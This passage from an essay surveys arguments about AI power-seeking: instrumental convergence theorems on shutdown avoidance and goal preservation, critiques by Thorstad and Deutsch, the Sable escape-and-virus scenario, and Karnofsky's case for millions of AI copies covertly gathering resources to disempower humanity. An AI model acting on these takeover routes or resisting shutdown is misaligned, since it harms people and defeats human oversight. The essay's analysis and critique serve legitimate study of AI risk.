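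For example, suppose an agent can enter a room where it can have only outcome A, or a room where it can have A or B. Half of all random agents prefer B, and they always choose the second room. The other half prefer A, which both rooms offer, so they choose either room with equal probability. In total, 75% of random agents choose the second room. If that room offers A and nine other outcomes, the figure is 95%, because only one agent in ten likes A best, and half of those still choose the second room.

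The result becomes a certainty if the extra power helps with every goal. Suppose that in the second situation the agent could take anything it could achieve in the first and push it a little further in any direction, as a person might with more money. Then practically every agent that wants anything will choose the second situation. Tarsney showed that it will also accept a small enough risk of a bad result to get there.

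These results cover several of the usual examples. A destroyed agent has only one future available, the one that happens without it. If the agent could produce that same future by surviving and doing nothing, survival never reduces its options. Free information doesn't reduce them either, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have otherwise.

Tarsney cautioned that this prediction has limits. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and his theorems don't determine which of two such options a random agent prefers. He proved that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controls nearly everything can bring about nearly any outcome, so it gives up very little by taking control.

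The forecast is therefore weakest for the systems people can study today, which choose among narrow options, and strongest for a machine that could take over the world. Tarsney didn't claim to have proved that such a machine would be a catastrophe. He thought it unclear whether removing an unwanted tendency from an AI would be hard.

### From wanting power to taking everything

The main criticism is that the argument proves too little. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguished three claims:

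| Claim | Thorstad's comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Power would help many agents to achieve their goals | Money would help him achieve many of his goals |
| Many agents would pursue power | He hopes to receive his salary every month |
| Many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently | Very few people seek total control over humanity |

Most arguments for catastrophe support only the claim that power would be useful to an AI, not that the AI would sacrifice humanity to get it. Thorstad could use more money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that the AI would care too little about such things to be stopped by them.

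Robbing a bank gives a person more money but rules out being both rich and honest. If the person cares about that outcome, the robbery isn't simply a gain in options, and Tarsney's theorems don't imply that they will commit it. The same would be true of an AI that cared how it obtained power.

Thorstad aimed his technical criticism at an older theorem. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues described an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. In one example it can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. The rooms lead to several further states, but shutdown leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues proved that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, going right is best at least as often as shutting down.

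Thorstad replied with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, so designers could make them safe by telling them about it. A defender could answer that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states no longer matters, and that number was the reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

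Thorstad also thought we could learn little about any actual agent from the theorem. An agent that gives shutdown the highest reward will shut down, however many shuffled versions of its rewards would have made it avoid shutdown. Predicting how a real AI will behave requires knowing how training produces its goals, and we can't learn that by counting possible goals.

The Dreamland criticism doesn't apply to Tarsney's two results, because they cover only choices where one option includes everything the other offers, and Dreamland doesn't include the rooms. His result about power that helps with every goal also requires no counting, since it holds for any agent that prefers some outcomes to others. But these results avoid the criticism by covering fewer choices.

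Thorstad then considered the argument that training will produce badly flawed goals. He accepted that the goals will be flawed, but an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned and nobody would need to fear it. He thought the well-known examples of worse flaws came mostly from simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

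That answer shows that a language model can understand what its users mean, when early Friendly AI writers had worried it might not. It is weaker evidence of how a powerful agent would act, because a machine with bad goals would have good reason to give the same answer. The incidents of 2026 mentioned in Section 5 show that understanding doesn't guarantee obedience, but they are still far from the indifference to humanity that the forecast requires.

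Other philosophers have made similar objections. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state may seek power without trying to obliterate its rivals, because it may also care a little about the people in them. Sharadin (2024) examined two accounts of what it means to promote a goal and found that neither supports the frightening conclusions. The economist-style argument from ignorance is also disputed. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

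Another criticism is about the claim that an AI would protect its own goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. The natural reply is that the agent still has the old goal when it chooses, and by that goal the change is a bad move. If the criticism succeeds, it also weakens the hope that a friendly AI would stay friendly. Early Friendly AI writers relied on an agent's tendency to protect its goals when they said that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

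Instrumental convergence therefore gives a reason to expect that a very capable agent would find power useful, and that many such agents would take it if doing so had no downside for them. Whether they would take it in ways that harm humanity depends on what else they care about. So the forecast of harm is less secure than the forecast that Kasparov will win. Its weakest part is the assumption about what the agents care about, which is a separate problem from being unable to foresee their moves.

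### Deutsch on prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, objects to all forecasts of this kind because he holds that nobody can predict events that depend on knowledge people haven't created yet. As he told Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, someone in 1900 who tried to forecast energy production would have left out nuclear power. Physicists didn't yet know that radioactivity could supply energy, and predicting that discovery would have required already making it. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power would probably have been wrong, because he wouldn't have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against it.

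The reasoning resembles Vinge's Principle, but it doesn't require a smarter agent. For example, people in 1900 couldn't predict later discoveries made by people no smarter than they were.

Deutsch calls a forecast that ignores this limit a prophecy. He accepts forecasts that rest on a good explanation. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth because they understand its orbit. Deutsch saw no such basis for the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

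In March 2011 Deutsch made his case to the Oxford Transhumanists. In a forum discussion of the talk, *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a participant answered that you can't predict the moves of a good chess program, but you know it will win.

This shows that we can sometimes predict the result of a discovery without knowing the discovery itself. But Deutsch's supporters reasonably replied that someone who predicts a strong program will win is applying an explanation he already has, which Deutsch allows, and that a chess program doesn't create knowledge in Deutsch's sense. The rules of chess also fix the possible results in advance, while no such rules limit what a superintelligence might discover, or what people might discover to defend themselves.

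Deutsch's own standard still allows a forecast of harm. He admires an argument in a Jules Verne novel, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, that glaciers form on land, and that the southern seas have far more icebergs than the northern ones, so there must be a continent. His explanation of the icebergs let him predict a continent nobody had seen. Instrumental convergence offers the same kind of explanation, so the dispute is again about whether that explanation is good.

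Deutsch also claims that people who try to forecast the unknowable lean towards pessimism, because they picture future problems but not the future ideas that would solve them. One participant in the forum discussion found this inconsistent, because people who know their estimates are too gloomy should correct them until they no longer know which way the estimates err. That is right about one's own estimates, but Deutsch can still notice an error that other people haven't corrected.

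He prefers to meet danger by creating knowledge faster. He says that a few people might be able to destroy civilisation but many more can work on defences, and that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilisation. This argument is more reassuring about dangerous people than about a machine that might create knowledge faster than all the defenders, and no past civilisation faced such a machine.

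### The demand for a story

Many people who hear the forecast ask exactly how the AI would win. If the forecast's defenders name a method, critics can explain why it would fail or how to prevent it. If they refuse, saying the machine would think of something better, they seem to be protecting their claim from criticism.

People who defend the prediction of danger by telling a story about how an AI could win face the problem Vinge had as a novelist, because their AI can use only methods they have thought of themselves. Such a story can show that at least one route to victory looks possible, but not which route a superintelligence would take. A detailed story is almost certainly wrong as a forecast. If a plot has twenty steps and each has an 80% chance of happening as described, the whole plot has about a 1% chance.

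In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. They think human extinction is the easy prediction and the method is the hard one. They also compare people to Aztecs who watched Spanish ships arrive and had no reason to expect weapons that killed at a distance with a bang.

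The middle part of the book, "One Extinction Scenario", nevertheless tells a story about an imaginary AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that built it, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus. As the title indicates, the story is meant as one possibility, not a forecast.

The melting ice cube is an example of an easy prediction, but it doesn't show that extinction is easy to predict too, because the ice follows laws that physicists have tested for centuries. The Aztecs' defeat is a closer comparison, but it depended on more than weapons the Aztecs couldn't imagine. The Spaniards had many local allies, and smallpox, which nobody had planned, killed enormous numbers of people. The comparison also takes hostile intentions for granted, and they are the part of the AI forecast most in doubt.

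Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* attributes the book's uncompromising tone to strategy as well as conviction. More cautious campaigners want to stay on good terms with universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedged messages and might respond to a plain one.

Hostile reviewers wanted evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said the book supported its extraordinary claim with only "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote that someone who read the book's title would expect a book full of evidence and wouldn't find one. They have a stake in the question because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They open by saying that their critics think this will destroy the world. Their own title makes the more serious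 charge that no observation could prove such stories wrong. Kraus (2025) was milder in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, since further work can settle an unsettled question.

The charge that this argument is unfalsifiable is partly right. Showing that one particular method would fail does not refute the claim that a superintelligence will win by a method nobody can imagine. If AI systems behave well for years, proponents can say that the systems are not yet capable enough or are biding their time. The claim that a superintelligence would win also cannot be tested safely.

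A forecast can be testable without specifying the method, however. The claim that Kasparov will beat a club player doesn't specify his moves, and a single game can count against it. But that claim rests on a long record of games, and a forecast about superintelligence has no such record. It therefore has to rest on premises that researchers can test separately.

Some of those premises can be tested. Researchers can give AI agents many different goals and see whether they gather resources they don't need or resist being switched off, and whether this becomes more common as the agents become more capable. If it doesn't become more common, that would count against the claim that agents pursue power as well as benefit from it. Researchers can also check whether agents take less when taking more would hurt someone, which bears on Thorstad's distinction between wanting power and wanting it regardless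 of the consequences. The hardest thing to test is how an agent would behave when it could really take over, and Tarsney's work suggests that the incentive to seek power would be strongest then.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a different case in his 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined". The essay asks what would happen if AI systems were very numerous but only about as capable as people, and sets aside the idea of a machine with brilliant plans.

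His main point was that training an AI takes far more computing than running one, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough computers to run a huge number of copies. Suppose, using inputs like his, that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second to work at human speed. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, enough for more than 300 million copies to work for a year.

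Such a population of AIs could earn money, buy more computers, pay or persuade people to help, and build up somewhere that armies couldn't easily attack. Karnofsky thought that if its members wanted to disempower humanity, people would face a threat comparable to a hostile civilisation. Each step uses means people already understand, so he could give a concrete story without inventing a weapon or relying on a move nobody can foresee.

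His argument also avoids most of the objections in Section 6. If one side wins by doing more ordinary work, it doesn't matter whether intelligence helps much with long-range strategy or whether chaos limits forecasts. The argument is easier to check, too, because researchers can measure how much computing a capable system needs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing as in the example, there would be about 30 million copies instead of 300 million, which is still more than the number of people in all the world's armies.

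But the copies would have to act together, and Section 5 described the disagreement over whether AIs would conspire and whether designers could prevent it. They would also have to gather resources without attracting attention while their owners could still switch off most of the computers. Above all, they would have to want power over people. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on a superior strategist, but it does depend on this motive, so Thorstad's objection applies to 300 million AIs of ordinary ability as much as to a single superintelligence.
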